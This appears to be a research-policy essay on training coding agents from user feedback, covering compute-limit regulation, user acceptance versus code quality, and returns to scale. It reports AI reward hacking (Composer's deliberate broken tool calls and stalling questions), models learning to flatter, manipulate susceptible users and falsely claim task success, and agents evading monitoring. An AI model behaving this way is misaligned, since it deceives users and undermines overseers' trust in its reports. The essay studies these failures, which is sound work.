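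Suppose an average agent session has 100,000 tokens and ends with the user either keeping or rejecting the work. A cycle of 5 billion tokens then contains 50,000 such judgements. Each judgement carries at most one bit of information, so the users supply at most 50,000 bits, or about 6 kilobytes. The training takes $10^{21}$ operations, or about $2 \times 10^{16}$ per bit.

Now suppose that a user of Tencent's tool writes a correction that contains 100 bits the model could not have predicted. Training on this 1,000-token example takes about $4 \times 10^{13}$ operations, or $4 \times 10^{11}$ per bit. By these invented but plausible figures, the information from Composer's users is about 50,000 times as expensive to train on. (Real sessions contain more than one judgement, and some bits are worth far more than others, but neither point makes the operations a better measure of what users contributed.)

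The case for compute limits is weaker here because a limit restricts how much training a company can do, while better data increases what the company gets from each operation. If user data made training twice as effective, a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations would perform like one trained with $2 \times 10^{24}$ on ordinary data, but the law would treat it the same as any other model trained with $10^{24}$.

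The same objection applies to better algorithms, and regulators can respond to either kind of improvement by lowering the limit, but they would have to notice it first. Scher and colleagues provide for tests of models trained with between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations, partly to detect progress that the operation counts do not show. Such tests seem necessary for any ban meant to last, because user data could improve models for years without any increase in compute.

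Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining is reasonable for a law that lets developers keep increasing compute, since pretraining compute was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote. It doesn't work for a ban, because pretraining can no longer grow. User data, simulated tasks and better algorithms would then be the main ways to improve a model, so the regulator would have more reason to pay attention to them.

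So far there is little evidence that learning from users would defeat a compute limit. Composer's published gains from live training are 2 to 3%, far less than a company would need to make up for a hundredfold cut in compute. Stored sessions might help more, but nobody has published a test that isolates their effect.

### Models that change for years or differ by customer

Companies may soon keep updating many models for years after release. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, argues that developers should continue training a released system whenever they can measure how well it performs. According to the paper, the usual practice of training a model, releasing it and fixing it later only postpones the problem of adapting to a changing world.

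The EU's rules can deal with this because they add up all of a company's work on the same model. California's total has no end date either, but its reporting duty is less suited to gradual changes. Developers must publish a new report when they release a "substantially modified" version. With a new checkpoint every five hours, each version would be almost identical to the one before, although a year's changes could add up to a lot. Large developers set their own criteria for a substantial modification, so a company could compare each version only with its predecessor. Comparing it with the last version that had a report would capture the accumulated changes.

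Even a cumulative count starts again when a company pretrains a new model. The company can keep the old model's sessions and train the new one on them. The new count includes the operations used to train on those sessions, and perhaps the operations used to generate them, but not the years of updates that made the old model good enough to attract its users.

Another problem is that Cursor may make separate versions of Composer for particular organisations. If it made 1,000 versions and gave each the equivalent of one live training cycle, it would use a total of $10^{24}$ operations, ten times MIRI's post-training limit. But each version would use only a tenth of the amount that requires approval.

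Whether a regulator should add these together is debatable. A version that has learned from one bank's programmers has learned nothing from the other 999 customers, so the total greatly exaggerates what any single version has learned. The risk is that the company later combines the versions. Under a European Commission rule, the training compute of a model made by merging or averaging weights includes the compute used to train all of the original weights.

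Customers who do the extra training themselves will almost never use enough compute to become providers under the EU's test. A customer who doesn't know how much compute was originally used to train a model above the $10^{25}$ FLOP limit can take a third of the limit, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, as the threshold. Composer's live training would take roughly two years to reach that threshold under the earlier assumptions.

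### Learning without changing the weights

A company can also store what it learns from users as text. After the login session, for example, an agent could save a note that it should never rewrite a test just to make it pass, and read it at the start of every later session. This would change the agent's behaviour without changing its weights.

Most compute limits don't cover learning that leaves a model's parameters unchanged. Scher and colleagues explicitly exclude prompting and other such methods from their definition of the methods used to create frontier models. The European Commission's clear rules concern parameter updates and the data for them, although it also asks companies, more broadly, to account for everything that contributed to a model's capabilities. California's phrase "other material modifications" might cover a very elaborate memory, although that would stretch the meaning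 of computing used to train a model.

Stored notes add to the compute the company uses to run the model. Reading 10,000 tokens of notes takes a model of Composer's size about $6.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations, so 1.5 million sessions with such notes would use about as much compute as one cycle of live training. Saving and reusing some of the calculations can reduce this. Aguirre's limit on operating speed would count this work, but generating the text in Composer's assumed 5-billion-token cycle would take only about $2 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP per second, thousands of times less than he allows.

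This gap is probably less serious than it looks. A note can record a preference or a fact about a project, but the model has to be capable enough to use it, and millions of sessions can't fit into the text an agent reads before starting work. A company that wants all its users to benefit will often prefer to train the improvement into the weights. Cursor's training with hints already does something similar, and it would count toward the compute limit.

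A more capable model can also make better use of the same notes, so a regulator who looked only at training might underestimate how much stored experience would help a new model on its first day. Testing the complete product with its memory switched on would detect this better than adding a larger allowance to the compute count.

### From a permitted tool to an agent

A compute limit applies to a model, but data from one model's users can help train another. The model used to collect the data may be small or narrow enough to fall outside most rules. Aguirre, for example, would exempt systems from his strictest liability rules if they are narrow in scope or can do little without direct human involvement. A code completion tool would probably qualify on both grounds, but records of its use could still help train an agent.

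Companies are already moving in this direction. Cursor first used its live training method on Tab and then adapted it for Composer. Dong and colleagues want to extend their method from completion to agents that use tools and work in many steps. Each example would then contain a series of changes to a project that ended in a result the user had verified, rather than a single corrected piece of code. Cursor's data from sessions with coding agents was also used to train Grok 4.5, which Cursor offers for finance and legal work too.

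Any training on this data would still count toward a limit on the agent. Tencent's tool handled at least 2.7 million requests a day, or about a billion a year. If each request gave 1,000 tokens, training an agent of Composer's size on a year's records for one pass would take about $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations. MIRI's draft would prohibit that as post-training. But many requests come from successive keystrokes in the same file, so a company could discard most of them and lose little. The draft would allow training on a tenth of the records with approval, and on a hundredth without it.

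Selecting the best records also takes computation, especially if another model has to read them all. Aguirre would count this as data preparation. The European Commission's general rule could include it too, though its examples cover only data generation.

A ban could also give companies a reason to stockpile data. During a long pause, a company could keep running its permitted tools, record every session and save the data until governments raised the limit. With years of new material on tasks that existing models had failed at, its next agent could improve more than the permitted increase in compute would suggest. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors access to the training data for every run above $10^{22}$ FLOP, so inspectors could at least discover where the data came from. But they would see it only when the company was about to use it, whereas a rule on consent or storage could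 apply when the company collects it.

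## Whether users' reactions reward better work

Training on users' reactions improves a coding agent only if users react more favourably to better work. To some extent they do. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, for instance, agents that solved more tasks also needed fewer corrections from a simulated user. But a real user's reaction depends on what they notice, care about and bother to report. Training reinforces whatever gets a good reaction, whether or not the work is good.

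### What users do with an agent's work

In the public sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, users objected to nearly half of the agent's turns and kept about 59% of its code. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a more conversational style of work, in which a developer chats with an assistant inside the code editor. They collected 11,579 sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot that 899 developers had saved in public projects. A language model labelled all 74,998 user messages, some with more than one label.

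| What the user does | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Adjusts existing or unfinished code | 24.8% |
| Describes a malfunction | 14.8% |
| Pastes an error log | 8.8% |
| Redirects the assistant because it missed the point | 7.2% |
| Tells the assistant to continue | 5.5% |
| Reports that an earlier fix has failed | 3.8% |
| Asks the assistant to review code | 2.7% |
| Confirms that something works | 2.7% |

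Users tell the assistant that it has succeeded only about once every six sessions, so a company mostly has to infer approval from silence. Silence is hard to interpret because users who give up also say nothing, and 58% of the sessions ended within three messages.

The most common label, a request for changes, is also ambiguous. Tang and colleagues found that users ask for changes either because the assistant misunderstood them or because their requirements have changed. Both can produce the same message, but only a misunderstanding counts against the assistant. Users also asked the assistant to check code or test results in 4% of messages. If a user accepts code because the assistant reviewed it and found nothing wrong, the acceptance partly reflects the assistant's own judgment.

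Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, examined 4,782 sessions from JetBrains' code editors and found that the user sent only one message in 51% of them. The mix of requests in longer sessions also differed markedly from that in three public collections, including those of Baumann and Tang, so the percentages above may not hold for a particular company's customers.

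### Accepted code and correct code

Suppose a developer asks an agent on 1 November for a page that lists next month's bookings. The agent writes code that adds 1 to the current month's number. The page correctly shows December's bookings, so the developer commits the code. On 1 December the code looks for bookings in month 13, and the page fails.

Every user signal on the first day was positive. Cursor normally receives a user's reaction within an hour of an edit, so the agent would have earned a good reward. By the time the page broke, 144 five-hour training cycles could have passed, and the complaint would be about a model that Cursor had already replaced. Short cycles keep the data on-policy, but the reward then reflects only the faults that users notice within hours.

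Training on the code that users finally kept, as Dong and colleagues do, would not solve this problem, because the developer kept the faulty line. An automatic test might not have caught the error either, unless someone had thought to include a date in December.

Baumann and colleagues have some evidence that acceptance and quality can diverge in real sessions. They used a program to search each project for known types of security flaw before and after a commit, and counted the new flaws. They then compared sessions by how much of the committed code the agent had written.

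| Who wrote the committed code | Agent's code that survived into the commit | New security flaws per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | – | 0.12 |
| Human and agent together | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| The agent, at least 99% | 65.0% | 0.47 |

A reward based on how much of the agent's code survived would have favoured the sessions in which the agent wrote almost everything, although their commits introduced three times as many flaws per line as those from sessions in which the user and agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues warn that the higher survival rate in the agent-written sessions may reflect less scrutiny rather than better code.

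The comparison does not prove that these users were careless, because the projects may have differed and users pushed back about equally often in all three groups. The users may have judged what the software did without reading the code, and even a careful reader could miss one flaw in about 2,100 lines. But the share of sessions in which the agent writes nearly everything rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over half in recent months. If users in those sessions read less of the code, acceptance is becoming a weaker sign of quality.

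### How Composer avoided bad scores

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues report two cases from Composer's live training, and neither required fooling users.

Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task.

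An example with invented numbers shows why training favored this. Suppose that success scores 1, failure scores −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of completing a task. An honest attempt then scores $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ on average, while a broken call removes the example from training, so it counts as 0. The broken call does better on any task with less than an even chance of success. A discarded example cannot reinforce the broken call directly, but each punished attempt makes honest attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, the broken call then becomes more likely.

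Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. In the example above, a broken call would then earn −1, so even a poor attempt would be worth making.

The other hack involved questions. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Jackson and colleagues could not simply punish questions, because they want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. (Agents may well ask too little. In Baumann and colleagues' data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.)

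According to Jackson and colleagues, the incentive for this habit never reversed, even at the point where more questions would become a nuisance, because of a quirk in the reward function that they do not describe. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. The researchers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

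Both hacks gave Composer a way to get a reward of 0. A similar option teaches Tab to withhold bad suggestions, but it does harm in an agent, whose user has asked for work and is waiting for it. Users presumably disliked both hacks, but the reward did not reflect that.

### When users reward the wrong thing

A reward can also record users' reactions accurately and still make a model worse. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model in repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described a temptation, such as drug use, and some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. Although the model had been through safety training, it learned to give this encouragement within a few rounds.

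It still learned this when only 2% of the users were open to such manipulation, and it behaved properly with almost everybody else. Suppose encouragement earns a reward of 1 from a susceptible user and −1 from anyone else. A model that encouraged everybody would earn $0.02 - 0.98 = -0.96$ on average and would soon stop. But a policy assigns probabilities separately in each situation, which includes what the model knows about the user. Once the model can recognise susceptible users, it earns 1 by encouraging them, and the disapproval of the other 98% no longer protects them.

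Williams and colleagues tried mixing in safety training and using another model to filter out harmful conversations. Both remedies helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change. The experiment's main weakness is that language models played the users, and their descriptions made some of them obviously gullible. Real people would give a model clues that are harder to spot.

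A case with real users followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The ratings were only one of the changes OpenAI blamed. The update also changed how the model used its memory of users and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave the simpler explanation that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

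OpenAI's evaluations before release looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead with the update because of the users' response. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching flattery because its own measures included thumbs ratings. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

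*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI defended the ratings by saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The two views are compatible, since a thumbs-up may mean only that the answer was pleasant. A coding agent can similarly please users, for example by praising a poor design instead of objecting to it.

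The following month, Meta published a more controlled experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one, so the team first trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, changing the weight on predicted hearts while keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million live prompts.

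| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely to receive one. The model that gave hearts the most weight therefore began to end conversations for no reason. When one user kept typing gibberish, it repeatedly said goodbye. Both of Meta's models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Composer had learned to ask more questions, and both changes resulted from what the reward happened to count.

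The 28% gain amounts to only about 280 extra hearts per million replies, which seems too little to justify a 16% lower helpfulness score. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness were generally correlated, so the loss does not prove that people like unhelpful answers. They attribute the trade-off to a limited training budget, in which more effort on hearts leaves less for everything else. Hearts conflicted more clearly with safety, because users seldom give them to refusals, even justified ones.

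Han and colleagues limited the problem by choosing the smaller weight, which produced no visible reward hacking. They also suggest counting hearts only when a reply already scores well on helpfulness. A coding company could similarly count a user's approval only when the code passes its tests.

Neither company describes a model that singled out vulnerable people, as the model in the 2024 simulation did. But Meta's biggest gains in hearts came from role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users probably most want to hear something pleasant.

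### Learning from what users write next

Users can explain what was wrong in a follow-up message, but not by clicking a heart or deleting a line. Researchers have tested whether models learn more from such messages, mostly with ordinary chatbots rather than coding agents.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) obtained mixed results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They took conversations in which users had complained about an answer and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers. They generated one set of answers with the complaint included in the prompt and another with only the original request. They trained two small models on the new answers, using 20,000 conversations for each set. The table gives the results for WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models.

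| Training data | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, with the complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test conversations, showing the complaint gave the best results. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users, showing the complaint gave much worse results than leaving it out, and Vicuna ended up below its starting point. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already contain clear instructions. A model that has learned to guess what users want may follow explicit instructions less closely. This would matter for coding agents, whose users sometimes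 write detailed specifications.

Liu and colleagues also tried the simplest method, which makes the model more likely to give answers that drew praise and less likely to give answers that drew complaints. It raised Mistral's score on MT-Bench, but Vicuna's score hardly changed there and fell on WildBench. Praise was a particularly doubtful guide. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

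In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply that feedback works but the usual evaluation fails to show it. They planted errors in good answers, such as a reversed condition in code, and asked a model to improve each answer with or without feedback. They repeated the test with complaints from real conversations.

| Model and data | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
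|---|---|---|
| Larger model, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Smaller model, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Larger model, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

They then looked at cases in which only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong language model to judge which answer was better. With real complaints, the judge chose the corrected answer in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A company that checks its training with such a judge could therefore discard a real improvement.

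This is a good reason to distrust automatic judges, but it does not fully rebut Liu and colleagues' finding. They used the same judge and instructions for both benchmarks, so a blind spot in the judge does not by itself explain why one score rose and the other fell. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested whether a model can revise an answer, which is easier than learning from the correction and doing better on the next request. On real complaints, their automatic test of whether the revision had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with a human annotator.

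They also used a model to classify whether each complaint should apply to everybody who asks the same question. Only 47.9% met that test, which limits what a company can learn from corrections. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then explains that it should be vegan, the correction is useful for that person but should not make every later recipe vegan. Similarly, one coding team's preferred naming style should not be applied to every user. Such feedback is better suited to training a version of a model for one organisation than a single model for everybody.

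Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to use a follow-up message without turning it into a score. After the user has replied to an answer, the method calculates how likely the model would have been to write each token of that answer if it had already seen the reply. It then compares this with the original probability:

$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i$$

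Here $p_i$ is the original probability of the answer's $i$th token, and $q_i$ is its probability given the user's reply. Training makes the token less likely if $A_i$ is negative and more likely if it is positive. Suppose a user asks for only yes or no, the model adds an explanation, and the user complains. Given the complaint, the probability of the first unwanted token might fall from 0.5 to 0.05, so $A_i = \log 0.1 \approx -2.3$, while the probability of "yes" would barely change. The update therefore falls on the part of the answer that caused the complaint, whereas a single bad score would count against the whole answer. Cursor's training with inserted hints works in much the same way, but uses a hint instead of the user's message.

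Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on all five measures, for instance from 83.9% to 85.0% on an instruction-following test and from 14.0% to 15.5% on hard mathematics and coding prompts. Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on a general chat test but lost about 1 point on the hard prompts. These results are encouraging for unlabelled data, though most of the gains are small.

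The method depends on the user being right. If a user insists on a mistake and the model tends to give in, the method will reinforce giving in earlier. The team reports that irrelevant messages do little harm, but this result doesn't cover corrections that are confident and mistaken.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction (2025)* also reports gains from users' natural feedback, on reasoning and other tasks, and like the experiments above it used stored conversations. *OpenClaw-RL (2026)* describes a system that updates a personal agent during use, based on the user's repeated questions, corrections and explicit feedback. For coding agents, however, *The Verification Horizon (2026)* describes current practice as mostly offline, with developers extracting feedback from old logs for the next round of training. The controlled evidence comes mainly from small chatbots, so it supports Cursor's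 live training of an agent only indirectly.

### Cheating that users can and cannot catch

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any step between the user's action and the final reward may have a gap. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users object because they want to get something done, so each attempted hack is in effect a bug report.

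Some hacks that work in simulation do not work with live users. Composer could recover a deleted function from a cache file in simulation only because Cursor had built the task by deleting working code. A live user normally asks for something that does not exist yet, so there is no answer to find. Users will also notice if the agent passes a faulty test but leaves their website broken.

The argument holds in general only if users notice the cheating and mind it, and the reward reflects their objection. Users could see Composer's needless questions, but Cursor discovered the problem by monitoring how often the model made edits. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. That is correct, but the dispute is over whether the reward does capture what users want.

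| Behaviour | What the user can see | Likely immediate reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately broken tool call | The task does not get done | Annoyance, which Cursor at first discarded along with the example |
| Needless question | The question | Mild annoyance |
| Flattery | All of it | Often approval |
| Changing a test to make it pass | The change, if the user reads the test | Correction or acceptance |
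| Claiming success after a hidden failure | Only the claim | Approval |
| Hidden security flaw | Software that works | Acceptance |

In another of their settings, Williams and colleagues tested false claims of success directly. A chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk people out of the trip, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book. The deception did not depend on users having vulnerable personalities, since anyone who cannot see the tool's output can believe a false report.

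Coding agents do far more that users don't see than a booking chatbot does. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis of their sessions by Transluce, a research organisation, which found that agents overstated their success in 1.8% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in 1.9%. Users therefore already meet agents that claim too much, although the analysis does not show that training on user reactions caused either behaviour.

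The incentive is strong even if users catch most false claims. Suppose an agent cannot complete a task. Admitting this earns −1, because the user is disappointed. Claiming success earns 1 if the user believes it and $-c$ if the user finds out, which happens with probability $d$. Honesty pays better only if

$$(1-d) - dc < -1, \quad\text{or}\quad c > \frac{2-d}{d}$$

If users catch half of the false claims, the penalty for being caught has to be 3 times the penalty for an honest failure, and if they catch a fifth, it has to be 9 times. A reward that treats every unhappy user alike, with $c = 1$, favours lying whenever a lie has any chance of success. Scoring an honest admission as 0 instead of −1 lowers the required penalty from 9 to 4 when users catch a fifth of false claims, but it creates another option worth 0, which Composer might learn to use too often.

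Even when nothing is hidden, a user usually sees only one agent's attempt. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) describes a system that replays a recorded session with a different agent and simulates how the same user would have responded. When 16 people replayed their own sessions, 14 changed their ranking of the agents. A user may therefore be satisfied with an answer only because they haven't seen a better one.

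Cursor could look for late failures by keeping a sample of accepted edits and checking months later whether somebody had to repair them. The results would arrive too late for on-policy training, but Cursor could use them to train a reward model that predicts, on the day of an edit, whether the code will need repair, much as Meta's reward model predicted which replies would receive a heart. The coding model might then learn to exploit errors in those predictions, so Cursor would have to keep checking them against what later happened to new edits. It would also need access to its customers' code long after the original session.

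## Whether the gains grow with the number of users

A company's users can keep improving its model without giving the company a growing lead. Gains compound if each round of training makes the next round's gain larger, for instance because a better model attracts more users, who supply more data. They are steady if every round adds the same amount and diminish if each round adds less than the last. These patterns look similar at first but soon diverge. In this invented example, the first round adds 1 point.

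| Pattern | Total gain after 10 rounds | Total gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding: each gain is 10% larger than the last | 15.9 | 1,164 |
| Steady | 10 | 50 |
| Diminishing: each gain is 10% smaller than the last | 6.5 | 9.9 |

Acceptance cannot compound for long because it cannot exceed 100%. If 60% of Composer's edits persisted and every round raised that share by a relative 2.28%, as in Cursor's A/B test, the share would reach 100% in the 23rd round. Gains that kept compounding would have to appear in a measure with no upper limit, such as the length of the tasks an agent can finish.

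The pattern a company gets depends on how much its model improves with extra data and how many extra users a better model attracts. Tencent's code completion tool offers some evidence about the improvement from data.

### What Tencent measured

Dong and colleagues' system, Echo, trains the model on the code that developers finally leave at the cursor. The editor sends a new request with every keystroke, whether the developer accepts suggestions or types by hand, so Echo can track changes to that code.

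Suppose a developer on the booking website is writing a function that calculates a price. The tool suggests multiplying the room rate by the number of nights. The developer deletes this, writes a line that also subtracts a discount, adds ten lines that send a confirmation email, and then opens another file. The gap now holds eleven lines, but the best suggestion would have been only the line with the discount. The second language model, known as the teacher, therefore has to cut the other ten, leaving a suggestion that a person can check in seconds.

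A further check removes contradictory examples. If the developer was deleting code, the right suggestion was probably nothing, so Echo discards the example if it contains code. Dong and colleagues then use one empty example for every ten with code, cut down on closing brackets and other trivial completions, and favour blocks of medium length. They also give less weight to very surprising edits, because many are large pieces of pasted text.

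The table gives the share of suggestions that users accepted and the share of all new code that came from the tool.

| Users | Acceptance before | Acceptance after | Tool's share of code before | Tool's share of code after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud staff, over five months | 25.7% | 35.7% | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| Outside users | 25.01% | 37.55% | 36.05% | 40.58% |
| Outside users, Python only | 24.80% | 41.78% | 41.30% | 46.83% |

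The acceptance rate among outside users rose by half, but the tool's share of their code rose by only an eighth. If they wrote as much code as before and accepted long suggestions as often as short ones, the tool must have offered about a quarter less code. Part of the higher acceptance rate therefore seems to come from making fewer or shorter suggestions, as with Cursor's Tab.

Dong and colleagues kept the main training set at 50,000 examples throughout the five-month rise, while they improved how Echo extracted, trimmed, checked and mixed them. The rise shows that careful processing helps, but it is not evidence that more data does. A company with fewer users could do the same processing.

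A group of 100 users could probably supply enough examples. If the filters kept one request in a hundred, Tencent would need 5 million requests to build its training set. Its 10,000 daily users make that many in less than two days, and 100 equally active users would take about six months.

The gain may also come from the teacher model. The small model may have learned from it where a useful suggestion should end, even though Dong and colleagues stress that the teacher only shortens and formats the code and leaves the logic alone. To separate this effect from that of the user data, Tencent could have used the same teacher to cut ordinary public code into equally short steps, then compared a model trained on that code with Echo. The published baseline was trained on existing human-written data, so it differs from Echo in both the source of the code and how it was prepared.

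The results for outside users make the improvement more credible, since the model evidently learned more than the habits of Tencent's staff. They give less support to the idea that a customer base keeps competitors out, because if data from a company's own programmers improves the product for strangers, any employer of several thousand programmers could collect such data.

Dong and colleagues ran one experiment on the amount of data, training on between 30,000 and 200,000 Python examples and comparing the suggestions with what real users had written. They scored the suggestions with BLEU, which measures how many short runs of text two passages share. Scores rose with the amount of data, apart from some outliers that they attribute to unstable training, and they conclude that the gains had not levelled off.

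That range covers fewer than three doublings, and a curve can rise throughout such a range even if each extra example adds less than the one before. BLEU is also a crude measure of code, because it scores `nights * rate` lower than `rate * nights` if the user wrote the latter, although both give the same price. The test covers one language and single suggestions, whereas an agent must plan a long series of actions. Above all, the examples did not come from successive, improving versions of the model, so the experiment could not have detected compounding.

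Some of Echo's settings suggest that parts of the data lose their value quickly. As the training set grew, Dong and colleagues found that they should reduce the proportion of empty examples, because the model soon learns when to suggest nothing and then becomes too reluctant to suggest anything. They also cut down on trivial completions, which the model already knows. More users mostly supply more of these common cases, so a company has to search through more and more data for examples the model can still learn from.

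The published gains also do not grow with the number of requests. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, about 150 times as many as Tencent's tool did, yet its acceptance rate rose by 28%, compared with 39% among Tencent's staff. The two companies started from different models and used different methods, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better, but it suggests that scale was not the main cause of either gain.

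### What a larger sample buys

A large user base has one definite advantage, which is that it can reveal smaller improvements. Suppose half of an agent's edits persist, and a new checkpoint raises that share by 2.28%, from 50% to 51.14%. The usual formula for the number of sessions in each arm of an A/B test is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the old and new shares. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With one edit per session, the answer is about 30,000 sessions per arm. (The earlier estimate of 10,000 edits assumed a starting share of 60% and asked only whether a difference already observed could be chance. A company planning a test needs more, because bad luck can hide part of a real effect.)

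The next table shows how long products of different sizes would need to collect data for both arms if they used all their sessions. It leaves out the wait to see whether an edit persists.

| Sessions per day | To detect a 2.28% rise | To detect a 0.5% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 days | 3.4 years |
| 100,000 | 14 hours | 13 days |
| 10 million | 9 minutes | 3 hours |

The smallest company can still find big improvements, but it could never tell which of its ideas were worth half a percent. The largest could find twenty such ideas and combine them into a gain of about 10%. Real tests need more sessions than this because sessions by the same developer resemble each other and so provide less independent evidence.

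Differences between users and tasks also add random error to each training update, and a batch four times as large halves that error. Jackson and colleagues needed large batches to make any progress with Composer, so a small company might wait weeks for enough user reactions to make one useful update. Once a company can fill a batch in the time it takes to train and test a checkpoint, extra users make each update more accurate but don't allow more updates. The gains in accuracy also shrink, since reducing the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many sessions.

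Rare cases are a better reason to want more users. If one session in 100,000 involves some obscure database, a product with 10 million sessions a day will get about 100 such sessions daily, while a product with 1,000 sessions a day will get one about every 100 days. The larger product's model can learn to handle that database, but the smaller product may never collect enough examples. This matters more if many of the tasks users bring are rare and if the model could not have learned the same thing from public code.

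### How fast the returns fall in other products

Economists have studied this problem in web search, where companies have learned from clicks for decades. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Microsoft's Bing and measured how often users clicked on the top result as searches accumulated. Clicks can change for reasons unrelated to Bing, such as fading interest in a news story, so they counted only the changes that they could trace to a new top result.

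The estimates imply that each doubling of the number of searches added about half a percentage point to the click rate, for a total gain of 6.1 points between the first search and the 5,000th. The first half point takes one extra search, and the last takes about 2,500. If Bing had all of Google's data as well as its own, its click rate would rise only from 23.5% to 24.8%.

A logarithmic curve like this can look like steady progress if the company is growing. Suppose two coding companies each double their users every year, and one always has twice as many as the other. Both models improve by the same amount each year, and the smaller company's model stays one year behind. The gap in quality stays the same, even though the gap in users doubles every year.

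Allcott and colleagues also estimated the effect of the full loop, in which better results attract more users, whose clicks improve the results further. The loop made changes in market share only about 1% larger. In the earlier formula for a self-reinforcing lead, $1/(1-ab)$, this corresponds to an $ab$ of about 0.01, far below the value of 1 at which a lead would keep growing. They call this part of their work speculative, partly because it relies on strong assumptions about why people click.

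The loop was weak partly because people hardly reacted to the quality of search results. When the researchers reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants, Bing's market share fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, though the drop could have been due to chance. Developers may well be more sensitive, since a bad coding agent wastes hours of their work, and the rapid growth of Claude Code and then Codex suggests that many of them will switch tools. So $a$ could be much higher for coding agents, even if $b$ is just as small.

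*Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) raised the possibility that extra data matters a lot, but only up to an amount that any serious competitor could collect. Data would then keep out very small companies but make little difference among large ones. *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) found a reason why such studies may underestimate the effect of scale. In data from Yahoo's search engine, having more information about each user made it easier to learn from other users. A coding company with long histories of the same developers might benefit in a similar way.

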